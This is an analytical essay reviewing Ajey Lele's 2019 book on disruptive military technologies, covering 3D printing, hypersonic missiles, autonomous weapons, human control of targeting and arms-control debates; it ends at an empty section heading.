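# Ajey Lele's "Disruptive Technologies for the Militaries and Security" (2019)

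## What is the book, and how does it say technology changes armed forces?

*Disruptive Technologies for the Militaries and Security* (2019) is a 234-page survey of new technologies and their military uses by Ajey Lele, an Indian defence analyst and former air force officer. Springer published it as an e-book in December 2018 and in hardcover in January 2019, in the engineering series Smart Innovation, Systems and Technologies. A disruptive technology displaces an existing technology or way of fighting, whereas an ordinary innovation improves it. Lele examines how disruptive technologies change armed forces and what armed forces must do to benefit from them.

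Lele has a master's degree in physics from Pune University, a master's and an MPhil in defence and strategic studies from Madras University, and a doctorate from Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. He began his career as an officer in the Indian Air Force and retired early, as a group captain, to do research. When the book appeared, he was a senior fellow at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), a New Delhi think tank that India's defence ministry funds, and headed its Centre on Strategic Technologies. The institute has since added the name of former defence minister Manohar Parrikar to its own (MP-IDSA). According to its profile of him, *Ajey Lele*, he is now its deputy director general and has written ten books and edited eight.

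### The contents

Lele says he aims more to understand how disruption works than to predict where technology will go. The first two of the book's fourteen chapters cover technology and disruption in general. The next eleven each cover one field: hypersonic weapons (missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound), new materials, 3D printing, renewable energy, genomics, artificial intelligence, big data, cloud computing, the Internet of Things (objects with sensors and network connections), blockchain (a shared digital ledger) and Industry 4.0 (the current merging of digital, physical and biological technologies in industry). The last chapter covers disarmament, arms control and arms races.

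The book has no chapter on quantum technology or directed-energy weapons, which include lasers and high-powered microwaves. Lele's earlier book, *Strategic Technologies for the Military*, has a chapter on directed energy, as well as chapters on robots, nanotechnology and biotechnology. He later covered quantum computers, cryptography and communications in *Quantum Technologies and Military Strategy*, whose publication MP-IDSA announced in May 2021.

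Some library catalogues list different contents for Lele's book. The University of Patras's record has sixteen headings, including a conclusion and a separate chapter on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select, attack and kill without human intervention. The published book instead covers LAWS in a subsection of the chapter on artificial intelligence, and the catalogue entry probably reflects an earlier plan.

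Most of the book's text is behind Springer's paywall, but the chapter abstracts, notes and reference lists are free, and a separate catalogue record lists the section headings of chapters 1 to 8. Most of Lele's articles on the same subjects are also free, including the IDSA paper *Hypersonic Weapons* (2017), which he updated for chapter 3. The articles are good evidence of his views, but not of how he expressed them in the book.

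### Disruption and innovation

Chapter 1 has a section called "Disruption Versus Innovation", and in a note to chapter 2 Lele explains "disruptive" as an upset to the orderly course of something, or "a discontinuity". He draws the contrast more fully in *Disruptive Technologies and Future Warfare* (2022), an article for the magazine Uday India. He associates innovation with upgrading and treats it as a rational process. Disruption, in his account, displaces an existing technology or market and changes the system around it. It is unpredictable and can do damage, although he mentions a view that it is a higher form of innovation.

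Lele uses Kodak as his example, both in the book's notes and in the article. The company dominated photography for a century, then lost its relevance when digital cameras, and later smartphones, removed the need for film. A better film would have been an innovation in Lele's sense, and Kodak would have been well placed to make it, but digital imaging made skill in film much less valuable.

The example in Lele's note closely follows a sentence in *Emerging Technologies and Military Capability* (2013), a policy brief that Andrew James wrote for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. The chapter's reference list cites the page containing that sentence. James went further than the definition of disruption by separating technologies that enhance an armed force's competence from those that destroy that competence by undermining existing training, equipment and doctrine.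 In his view, most emerging technologies are incremental improvements that enhance competence and give the military little trouble.

The American studies in the chapter's notes are more practical. In one of them, *Game Changers* (2013), Shawn Brimley, Ben FitzGerald and Kelley Sayler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that advanced technology was spreading quickly and that the United States should not assume its lead would last. They wanted annual reports to Congress on defence research, a standing task force on next-generation technology and several years of war games. In a review, Cheney Peters and Krajewski noted that the study came out of war games with the Pentagon and covered 3D printing, autonomous drones, directed energy, cyber capabilities and the modification of human performance.

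Another is *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), by a committee of the US National Research Council. According to the summary in New Space Economy's *Forecasting Disruptive Technologies and Anticipating Disruptive Innovation* (2026), the committee wanted forecasters to focus less on which prediction would come true and more on which early signals to track. Lele similarly prefers understanding to extrapolation, but the committee also sketched a working system for collecting the signals.

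The reference lists of both opening chapters omit Clayton Christensen, the Harvard business scholar who made "disruptive technology" a common phrase in the 1990s. Christensen used the term more narrowly than Lele does, for a product that is at first worse by the standards of established customers, finds other buyers because it is cheaper or simpler, and improves until it takes the main market. Upadhayaya (2025), in *Emerging Frontiers*, a later Indian book on military technology, devotes a section to Christensen and defines emerging, disruptive and niche technology separately. Lele's looser usage matters once he applies the term to eleven different fields.

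### Tanks and transport

Chapter 2 has two military case studies, "Tanks" and "Transportation Systems". Only buyers can read them, but the reference list shows Lele's sources. For the tank, he used accounts of its invention in Britain during the First World War, two general histories of tank warfare and a study of the battle of Cambrai subtitled *The Myth of the First Great Tank Battle*. At Cambrai, in November 1917, the British broke into the German line with several hundred tanks, then lost much of the ground to a counter-attack. For transport, he used two histories of railways in war and some works on air power. A note mentions the balloon corps that Thaddeus Lowe organised for the Union army in 1861, during the American Civil War.

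The tank fits the definition more easily than the railway does. James cites cavalry on the Western Front as a military system that new technology made obsolete, and adds that planners accepted this only after the carnage of battle. Railways made a less visible change. They replaced the long march and the horse-drawn supply column, and so changed how many men a state could send to a front and keep fed there. The railway is a useful precedent for Lele because, like most of the technologies in his later chapters, it was not a weapon in the ordinary sense.

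### From the civilian market to military advantage

Lele's general argument has four steps, and he makes the first most clearly in the 2022 article. He writes that computers, the internet and satellite navigation started in defence and reached civilians later because governments spent so much on military research during the world wars and the Cold War. Globalisation and economic liberalisation then reversed the order. Companies now develop new technology for the market and armed forces adopt it afterwards, so a state has to watch civilian technology for military uses. In 2013, James similarly expected defence to become a follower in most areas of technology.

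This step holds well for cloud computing and big data, but not for hypersonic weapons, which have almost no civilian market. Judging by the headings of chapter 3, the American, Russian, Chinese and Indian governments are developing those themselves. The civilian-first order is also not new, as Lele's own railway case shows. The older arrangement partly survives even in the United States. DSTA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from Singapore's defence technology agency, describes the Pentagon as still funding fundamental research through its agency DARPA while it looks for opportunities in the commercial sector.

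The second step is adoption, in which Lele asks militaries to work out a new technology's strategic use, how it fits into their existing forces and what it could add to them. The third step is a change of doctrine, the principles by which a force fights, and the fourth is the advantage itself. Lele counts deterrence as part of that advantage because a state with superior technology may sometimes avoid a war altogether.

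When this sequence goes far enough, strategists call it a revolution in military affairs (RMA), a change in how wars are fought that new technology brings about together with new doctrine and organisation. The idea has Soviet origins. CNAS (2013), in a commentary that followed *Game Changers*, recalled that Soviet planners began to worry openly in the early 1980s about a "military-technical revolution" in the United States. CNAS expected the coming decade to be the most disruptive since then. James cites Blitzkrieg and carrier strike as cases where new technology and reorganisation together produced a new kind of warfare.

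Lele is more cautious about the third step than writers on this subject usually are. He writes that managing new technology "can also entail doctrinal changes", which allows for technologies that bring benefits without them. Where doctrine does have to change, he treats that change as the way to turn a technology into a concrete advantage, so buying the equipment is only part of the work.

### Printing a spare part

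3D printing, or additive manufacturing, is a good example of the four steps because it is modest and there is some evidence from the field. A printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design. In the abstract to chapter 5, Lele contrasts printing with computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut parts to programmed instructions, and expects it to disrupt existing production methods within a few years. In the 2022 article he adds that CNC manufacture means ordering a fixed number of units, whereas a printer can make a single piece. That overstates the difference, since a CNC workshop can also cut one part, but printing does need less tooling and preparation.

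Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, began as a civilian technology. *Additive Manufacturing in a Joint Warfare Scenario* (Rama Mohan and Tewari, 2024) dates it to 1984, when it was meant to make prototyping faster. Armed forces then adopted it, and the US Navy, for example, has put printers aboard the amphibious ships *Essex* and *Bataan*. Supply practices then have to change, because a unit that can print a replacement bracket near the front no longer has to order one from a factory or keep one in store. Lele's article makes this point about production at unit level. According to Rama Mohan, a serving Indian air commodore, and Tewari, a retired brigadier, the book itself says that printing eases logistics and improves the tooth-to-tail ratio, the proportion of fighting troops to the people who supply and support them.

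Rama Mohan and Tewari's own paper is largely about why this has not happened yet. Ukraine has used 3D-printed fins to steady grenades dropped from drones, and has also used printed body armour and prosthetics. In 2023 Australia gave it three metal printers, which produced a hinge for a troop carrier's door and a special tool for the M113, an armoured carrier. Rama Mohan and Tewari think it is too early to conclude anything from these examples. They are slightly inconsistent, classing the hinge as a critical part but saying elsewhere that nobody has printed critical parts. Australia has also certified two printed aircraft brackets as airworthy, one for the rudder of an F/A-18 fighter and one for the landing gear of a C-130J transport.

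The main obstacle they describe is certification. Two copies of a printed part can differ in their internal structure, so inspecting one does not show that the next is sound, and the usual methods of approving aircraft parts do not apply. An enemy who altered a design file could also put a fault in every part printed from it. When they wrote, India's military airworthiness agency had approved one non-critical printed part and was working on a critical one. They call printing no more than a "technology demonstrator" until printed parts have survived battle.

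The example supports Lele's order of events but includes a stage that his four steps cover only briefly. Slow institutional work on standards, testing and training comes between adoption and advantage, and for spare parts it has caused more delay than the printers have. James emphasized this stage, observing that twenty years had become a normal development time for a major weapon system during the Cold War, while new designs of roadside bomb were appearing in Afghanistan about once a month.

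Printing may also do little to change fighting. In 2022, Lele himself called it more of a "backend technology" that would mainly affect the defence industry. In *Three A's of Military Logistics* (2018), Stanley Lockman had similarly expected the technologies that people associate with killer robots and weapons on demand to affect logistics most.

### How much does "disruptive" cover?

Lele calls both solar panels and hypersonic missiles "disruptive," and it is hard to find a clear test in his selection for what the word excludes. The energy chapter covers water, solar, wind and geothermal power and biomass, several of them very old. The materials chapter includes graphene and metamaterials, which are plausible candidates, but also Kevlar, which has been sold since the 1970s, and polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of ore on the sea floor. Solar power could help an army by reducing the fuel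 it has to haul, but the definition should make it clear whether that displaces a way of fighting or just makes the existing one cheaper.

James's distinction between technologies that enhance competence and those that destroy it would settle more of this. Solar panels at a base enhance competence because they leave a soldier's training and doctrine much as they were. The tank destroyed the competence of cavalry. If hypersonic missiles work as Lele expects and existing defences cannot intercept them, they would do something similar to the crews and equipment of those defences. Lele had access to the brief, and the survey would have had a clearer structure if each chapter had said whose skills the technology makes useless. INSS's *Disruptive Technologies in Current and Future Warfare*, from the US National Defense University, also applies the word "disruptive" broadly, to sensing, quantum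 technology and biotechnology, though it does tie disruption to "asymmetric leaps" by which a small state might overtake a stronger one.

If disruption is as unpredictable as Lele's article claims, nobody can know in advance which technologies will be disruptive, so the book's eleven chapters are better read as a list of candidates. Some of these will be fads. RSIS's *Hypersonics* (2019) compares militaries to teenagers in their weakness for the next big thing, and counts nuclear weapons and the information-technology revolution in military affairs of the 1990s among past crazes. Nuclear weapons are a strange example, but the warning about enthusiasm is fair.

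The other problem is how far technology decides the outcome of a war. In the abstract to chapter 2, Lele writes that technology "appears to have been at the centre of deciding outcomes of war", through its presence or its absence, but the book description that Springer and the institute both publish starts from the premise that technology alone cannot win a war. These claims are consistent if winners usually need technology but always need other things too. Lele seems to mean this, and it fits the argument about doctrine.

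It does weaken the first claim considerably. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany but lost the campaign in six weeks, chiefly because the German army had learned to use armour, radio and aircraft together. Technology was central to that outcome only in the sense that both sides had it. Lele goes further in the abstract to chapter 1, where he says technology has "single-handed" brought about the major change in human life, which is hard to reconcile with the rest. In his brief, James warns directly against such language. He writes that scholars of innovation have widely discredited the idea that a new technology leads inevitably to change, and that politics and bureaucracy help determine which technologies a military adopts.

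## How does Lele treat artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons?

Judging by the section headings of chapter 8, on artificial intelligence (AI), Lele first categorizes AI and describes its technologies, then covers five military uses: C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), robotics, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), virtual reality and cybersecurity. Of these, only LAWS are weapons as such, while the others mostly help people to see, decide, train or protect their networks.

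In his 2022 article for Uday India, Lele calls AI the most debated disruptive technology at present. He uses the term to cover smart sensors, intelligent robots, automation, autonomous weapons and products made from large and small data sets. He writes that AI's distinctive feature is that it adapts itself, using algorithms that recognise regularities and so allow a kind of self-programming. This is a fair description of machine learning, but much of the equipment he includes does not learn, a problem that recurs in his account of weapons.

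Lele thinks the strength of a military AI system depends on the data available to it, and he wants armed forces to collect accurate data and share it with the relevant agencies. He expects AI to bring faster and better decisions. Commanders have to fight in cities, limit harm to civilians and cope with many unknowns, and AI could offer them a range of options in real time. He also sees uses in training, war games, logistics and intelligence assessment. He adds that some machines could make battlefield decisions on behalf of people, and that machines may sometimes replace troops on the ground.

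### What makes a weapon autonomous

Lele gave the fullest open account of his views on autonomous weapons in *Debating Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), an article published in IDSA's Journal of Defence Studies in the same month as the book's hardback edition. He writes that armed forces develop AI to improve existing defence systems and to create new weapons. In the terms of the book's first chapter, the first purpose is closer to innovation and the second to disruption. He doubts that autonomous weapons will necessarily displace any particular conventional weapon, but thinks they could cause more lasting disruption to existing methods of fighting.

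Lele defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. He took the wording from a 2017 United Nations paper by Neil Davison. Noor credits the same definition to the International Committee of the Red Cross in *Laws on LAWS*, an article for the US Air Force's Air University. An AWS that can kill is called a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). Lele thinks no definition of LAWS can be foolproof because it is hard to say which actions are lethal. For example, an attacker who took control of a dam's gates could cause a flood and drown many people, even though cyberwarfare is supposedly bloodless.

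Autonomy gives him more trouble than lethality does. He distinguishes three levels of it:

- A person controls a tele-operated system from a distance, as with the Predator and Reaper drones.
- An automated or semi-autonomous system follows pre-programmed parameters and needs no command. His example is Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that on-board systems fly, usually while people monitor it.
- A fully autonomous system decides about its own operations and "can even learn and adapt to new information". His example is the Aegis Combat System, which the US Navy and several others use on their warships. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, and the system can handle everything from detection to the kill.

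Lele also sorts weapons by what people do during an attack. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in the decision. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, people only watch. He believes that most present-day AWS still have a human in the loop and that the trend is towards having one on the loop. The first claim contradicts his own definition of AWS as weapons that attack without human intervention, because a weapon with a human in the loop needs a person's approval for each attack.

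The two scales also measure different things. Global Hawk carries no weapons, so its ability to fly itself has no bearing on who decides to shoot. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons avoids this problem by covering only targeting. In Noor's summary, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets once someone has activated it, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon needs a human command to attack.

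Lele uses Aegis as an example of full autonomy, but it is a poor example of a system that learns. He lists it among the "dumb" systems that can operate autonomously. It dates from the 1970s and applies rules that people set beforehand, which would make it an automated system in his scheme. He may consider learning optional, since he writes only that autonomous systems "can even" do it, but then little separates Aegis from Global Hawk except that Aegis has weapons. Noor calls Aegis semi-autonomous. It is best known for an attack that people decided on, in July 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Noor recalls that the initial explanation was human error in interpreting the machine's signals.

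His short history of the subject is just as loose. It includes Nikola Tesla's wireless boat of 1898 and the Goliath, a small German demolition vehicle of the Second World War, although people steered both remotely. Lele does warn that not all the systems he lists were fully autonomous.

### The advantages and their price

Lele writes that autonomous systems could be "faster, better, cheaper". They can make split-second decisions and operate in places with nuclear, chemical or biological contamination. A machine without a crew needs no life support, so designers can make it smaller and stealthier and give it more range and endurance. He adds that such systems could cost a third as much as manned platforms to buy and two-thirds as much to operate.

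Both figures date back to at least 2001. Lele takes them, in nearly the same words, from Guetlein (2005), *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper that a US Air Force major wrote at the Naval War College. Guetlein took them from a November 2001 Business Week article about robotic jet fighters that might be ready by 2008. The aircraft was probably Boeing's X-45, an unmanned combat aircraft that the US Air Force and DARPA were developing at the time.

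GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, records that officials initially wanted that aircraft to cost a third as much as the Joint Strike Fighter, the manned jet now known as the F-35. The trade magazine Assembly reported a similar figure as a claim by Boeing. Guetlein turned this into a statement that unmanned systems "are" one-third the cost of manned ones. Lele was more careful and wrote "could be", but his estimate for autonomous weapons in general still came from a price target for a single American jet.

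The running-cost figure does not fit the programme's targets, because paying two-thirds as much would save only a third. GAO gives a goal of operating and support costs at least 75 percent lower than the Joint Strike Fighter's, and FAS's *X-45 Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV)* gives a target of cutting a squadron's lifetime cost by 50 to 80 percent. The figure may originally have been "two-thirds less".

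Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Heavyweight Contender* (2002) reported that the Air Force had added missions and range to the X-45, which made the planned operational version a third larger and raised doubts about whether it would still be cheap. A year later, GAO reviewed 15 technologies and other attributes that the aircraft needed. The Air Force and DARPA put the chance of success at 30 to 70 percent for ten of them, including an affordable unit cost, and below 30 percent for the other five, including "adaptive, autonomous operations". The aircraft never entered service.

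The X-45 would not have been an AWS by Lele's definition either. It was supposed to take off, fly and land by itself, but GAO lists human involvement in targeting and weapons delivery among the original requirements. The savings would have come from removing the pilot, so a remote-controlled aircraft would save much of the same money. FAS explains that a cockpit adds weight and cost, and that typically 80 percent of a combat aircraft's useful life goes on training pilots and keeping them proficient.

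Autonomy itself has two main advantages, speed and independence from a radio link, and Lele lists only the first. Guetlein had noted that weapons without a constant link to an operator need less of the military's scarce bandwidth. Jamming has since made independence from the link more important, because a drone that can finish an attack by itself is still dangerous after it loses its signal.

### Are autonomous weapons defensive?

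Lele expects fully autonomous weapons to be used mainly for defence. He argues that no machine can decide why, when, where and how to start a conflict unless someone has programmed it to, so a weapon may not be able to choose a target on its own. He therefore sees lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) mostly as systems that respond to an incoming threat.

This argument confuses starting a war with choosing a target. Governments, not weapons, start wars, so by Lele's test a bomber would be defensive too. Choosing a target is a much smaller decision, and one that a machine must be able to make to count as an AWS under his definition. Lele also weakens his argument when he writes that every weapon system in a war can count as offensive once the war has begun.

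He is on firmer ground when he describes what armed forces had actually bought by 2019. Most of his examples are defences against missiles and rockets:

- The close-in weapon system (CIWS), a radar-guided gun, is a ship's last line of defence, against threats within two miles.
- Iron Dome protects Israel from short-range rockets and shells, and had made about 1,500 successful interceptions by 2015, according to Israel.
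- THAAD, an American system, intercepts ballistic missiles in a process that he describes as fully autonomous from identification to destruction.

Lele explains that autonomous weapons were used first for missile defence because an incoming missile leaves a person very little time to act. A missile is also much easier for a machine to recognise than a fighter in a village. Neither reason suggests that autonomous weapons would stay limited to defence, and Lele expects them to be used for attack too. At the end of the article, he predicts that robots and armed drone swarms could, within a few years, become more effective and usable lethal autonomous weapon systems than missile defences. Earlier, he describes Perdix, a Pentagon project for swarms of 20 or more drones that decide collectively and reorganise themselves when some drop out.

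He also recognises that defensive weapons can alarm a neighbour. When the United States deployed THAAD in South Korea during the 2017 crisis with North Korea, China objected because the radar could, in theory, collect information from inside Chinese territory.

Lele's evidence for weapons that fire on their own initiative is much weaker. He names two American ground robots, PackBot and SWORDS, which he says served in Afghanistan and could decide to open fire. He gives no source, and the claim is wrong. Soldiers in Afghanistan used PackBot, which was unarmed, to search caves and deal with bombs. The US Army deployed SWORDS to Iraq. It carried a machine gun, but a soldier drove it and fired the gun by remote control. Both robots, like the Predator, belong at the tele-operated level. More than three years into the Afghan war, Guetlein still described weapons that could kill without a human in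 the loop as future designs, and thought autonomous technology for land warfare was yet to come.

### Harpy, a weapon that hunts radars

Harpy, an Israeli weapon in service since the 1990s, would have been a better example. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Noor includes it among the weapons with some autonomy that countries already use, but Lele's article leaves it out. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote in 2015 that loitering munitions search for targets "within a general class, such as enemy radars, ships or tanks", a definition Gordon quotes in a student paper.

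Before launch, Harpy's crew chooses the area to search and the kinds of radar signal that count as targets. The weapon flies to the area and circles while its receiver searches for those signals. When the receiver detects a match, the weapon dives onto the radar and explodes, without anyone approving that particular attack.

Harpy is clearly an AWS by Lele's definition, since it searches for, identifies and attacks radars without human help. It is probably also a LAWS, because radars usually have crews nearby, although its designers meant it to destroy equipment. Harpy does not fit clearly into any of his three levels. It keeps to pre-programmed parameters and does not learn, like an automated system, but it also determines which radar to hit, and Lele treats making decisions as a mark of full autonomy. People are out of the loop during the attack and may not be watching, but they decided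 to launch the weapon and chose where it would search and for what.

The example also shows that an autonomous weapon can be offensive without deciding to start a war. Harpy flies into enemy territory and destroys air defences so that other aircraft can follow, which is the job the US Air Force first intended for the X-45. Lele had a similar case available in Guetlein's paper, which describes an American design for a small missile that would scan an area with laser radar for almost an hour and destroy anything that matched a pre-programmed target.

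One passage in Lele's article fits Harpy much better than his levels do. He writes that present-day systems are "autonomous after launch" and pre-programmed for a limited task, and that once such a system has decided to fire, it is very unlikely to change the target or hold back. For Harpy, this correctly places the human decision before the launch.

### "Nothing called total autonomy"

Lele concludes that at the present level of technology "there is nothing called total autonomy". He uses the term for a machine that decides by itself to start work and sends out autonomous weapons, which then choose the type, target and place of attack. He expects that some human involvement will always remain, if only at a distance.

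That was true in 2019, and no known weapon has reached such autonomy since. But the standard is so demanding that Harpy, which can kill people without anyone approving the attack, falls far short of it. It is more informative to ask how much people decide in advance and how much they leave to the weapon, and the evidence on this has changed a good deal.

Claims of autonomous killing have sometimes exceeded the evidence. Noor cites a UN report that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone hunted down fighters in Libya in March 2020, but says it remains unclear whether the drone was fully autonomous at the time.

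In June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave New Scientist a more specific account, of a test in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line in "Terminator mode", and human-piloted drones later showed that they had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes Kokhanovskyy, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", and treats the deaths as established and probably the first of their kind. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the test as still unconfirmed. Some caution is reasonable, because Kokhanovskyy sells drones and was speaking at an event hosted by Ukraine's embassy.

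If his account is right, people still chose the area and the moment, as they do with Harpy. But Harpy finds radars by their signals, whereas these drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

The test also bears on Guetlein's forecast, cited by Lele, that autonomous weapons could eventually bring about a revolution in military affairs. Guetlein allowed two decades for this and expected armed forces to stop requiring a person to identify each target before an attack. Ukraine apparently tried this 19 years later. However, such a revolution would also require new doctrine and organisation, which one test does not provide.

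The strongest physical evidence comes from a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news report that draws on the New York Times, describes a small winged drone heading for a petrol station. It crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and unencrypted object-recognition software. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

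The investigators work for one side in the war, but hardware and readable code are better evidence than a manufacturer's recollection. Katola's title could mislead slightly, because the drone was apparently heading for the petrol station, not the people it killed. The computer also supports Lele's argument that military technology now comes from the civilian market. Ruberry notes that the computer is not on sale in Russia but is available through resellers.

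Other systems of 2026 leave more to people. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Martyshchenko (2026) reports for Radio Svoboda on software used in Ukraine that can detect a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a small square, sometimes before the pilot can see it. This case does not fit Lele's categories well, because a pilot who approves an attack without seeing the target is formally in the loop but is mostly relying on the software's judgement.

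## What dangers does he see, and can arms control contain them?

In the abstract of his last chapter, on arms control, Lele warns that progress in modelling, simulation and virtual reality could reduce the need to test weapons. Armed forces could then bring some technologies into service sooner, leaving very little time to understand their limitations and improve on them. He expects this to strain regional and global governance.

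### Can simulation replace testing?

Simulation can replace some trials when engineers understand the physics and have real measurements to check the model against. After the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, its laboratories could use computer models to judge whether existing warheads would still work because they had data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. The designers of a new hypersonic glider lack that much data, and no wind tunnel reproduces all the conditions of a long flight at once, so they still have to flight-test it.

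Software that recognises targets is harder to test in simulation, because a simulator contains only the situations its programmers thought of, and an enemy will look for the ones they missed. Still, a drone can fly thousands of virtual missions for less than the cost of a real trial, and some of these will expose faults that a short trial would not. Simulation therefore reduces the time for learning only if armed forces use it instead of trials.

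Current rules still require militaries to test, at least on paper. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic operational testing, and more testing after changes to a system. In October 2024 India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, launched the defence ministry's framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), which gives developers and evaluators criteria for reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These are guidelines, so their effect depends on whether the services refuse to buy systems that fail them. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, which is hard to do without test results. India has not joined the protocol, so it has no treaty obligation to review new weapons.

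The outcome Lele fears is more plausible than his explanation for it. In May 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to fewer than 50 people. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Ukraine tested its "Terminator mode" drones on the front line. Budgets and war can both reduce the time available to find a weapon's faults, whether or not simulation improves.

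### Hypersonic missiles and deterrence

In his 2022 article, Lele writes that hypersonic technology, like AI, could dictate the future of warfare. He describes two kinds of missile, both faster than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a ballistic missile and then glides to its target. A hypersonic cruise missile uses a scramjet, a jet engine that takes in air at very high speed. He writes that current defences such as THAAD and Russia's S-400 cannot intercept these missiles, and he expects them to challenge the existing notion of nuclear deterrence.

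The article does not explain how hypersonic missiles would weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side believing that the other could strike back after an attack. They would weaken it if they allowed one side to destroy the other's weapons or command posts before it could respond. Their ability to get past missile defences, by contrast, might even help deterrence. Rakesh Sood, in *New technologies and arms control*, recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 to keep each other vulnerable, on the theory that this would deter both. The United States left the treaty in 2002. By the treaty's logic, a missile that no defence can stop restores the mutual vulnerability that missile defences had reduced.

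Existing ballistic missiles are also fast and hard to stop. The warhead of an intercontinental missile comes down at more than Mach 20, while a glider loses speed in the atmosphere and may take longer to cover the same distance. The United States has only a few dozen interceptors to defend its territory against such warheads, so Russia could overwhelm them without gliders. Lele counted more than 30 countries with ballistic missiles in 2019, and he argued for automating missile defences because even these missiles give little warning.

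The important difference between the new missiles and ballistic missiles is flight path rather than speed, since many of the ballistic missiles that THAAD can intercept also exceed Mach 5. Gliders fly lower, so ground-based radar detects them later, and they can turn, so the defender cannot be sure where they are going. The defender also may not know whether they carry nuclear warheads, which could cause a mistaken nuclear response in a crisis. This danger is serious but narrower than Lele suggests.

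His claim about interception also needs qualifying. In May 2023 an American-made Patriot battery in Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal, which Russia calls hypersonic. But the Kinzhal is essentially an air-launched ballistic missile, so shooting one down is weak evidence that defences can stop gliders. Lele expected defences to adapt. In 2019 he noted that THAAD's manufacturer was proposing an extended-range version to counter gliders, and in 2022 he mentioned possible defences such as lasers, high-powered microwaves, railguns and clouds of particles.

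### The legal objections to autonomous weapons

Faster missiles give states another reason to make their defences autonomous. The main objections to such autonomy are based on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war.

International humanitarian law requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants. Lele reports that scientists and scholars want a ban on autonomous targeting because this would be very hard for machines, though he adds that it is often hard for people too. He also writes that a machine identifies both a battle tank and an old lady in a wheelchair as a "set of bits and bytes". This is a poor example, because image-recognition software can usually tell a tank from a wheelchair. It is much harder to tell a farmer with a rifle from a guerrilla, or to recognise that a soldier is trying to surrender.

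IDSA's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, a comment from January 2018, adds the principle of proportionality, which Lele's article does not name. Attackers must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Harpy's crew can make that judgement before launch, but cannot revise it if a bus stops beside the radar an hour later. The comment also gives arguments for autonomous weapons. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so its owners can sacrifice it to save lives, and no emotions to cloud its judgement. Tank and naval battles may also involve few civilians, though this argument is much weaker in the cities where Lele expects armies to fight than at sea.

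On accountability, Lele relies on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that nobody should use a weapon if it is impossible to identify who is responsible for the casualties it causes. Lele sees a clear chain of responsibility when a person chooses the target, running from whoever pulled the trigger to the commander who gave the order. If a machine chooses it, people may not be able to tell whether a mistake came from a flaw in the program or from the machine's own decision-making. He compares this to an autonomous car that drove too slowly, where it was unclear who should get the ticket.

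He overstates how dependable the chain of human responsibility is. The US Navy, for example, disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Noor, supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a state is legally responsible for its weapon even when the weapon behaves unexpectedly. Opponents answer that a commander would face only civil liability, not direct criminal responsibility. Both could be right, and victims might then get compensation without anyone going to prison.

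The remaining objection is loss of human control. Lele writes that most states want people to control both target selection and the attack, but disagree about what counts as meaningful control. He quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who saw an emerging consensus against "entirely" delegating these decisions to machines. That wording would still allow a lot of autonomy, since even Harpy's crew decides what kind of radar it will attack.

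Lele concludes that it is "high time" for states to develop norms for researching and deploying LAWS. He also calls for a treaty or other multilateral regime to regulate them, or "even prohibit them if needed". He says the preceding arguments establish this, but the last of them is closer to a reason for waiting, because he argues there that morality will evolve along with the technology and that people will grow more comfortable with AI in weapons.

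At the end of the article, Lele advises armed forces to deal with the legal, moral and arms-control problems of autonomous weapons in order "to continue to keep these weapons in their arsenal". He also thinks nobody has yet properly explained or advertised their value as a deterrent. Overall, he favours rules that would let armed forces keep them, with prohibition as a last resort.

### Why control is difficult

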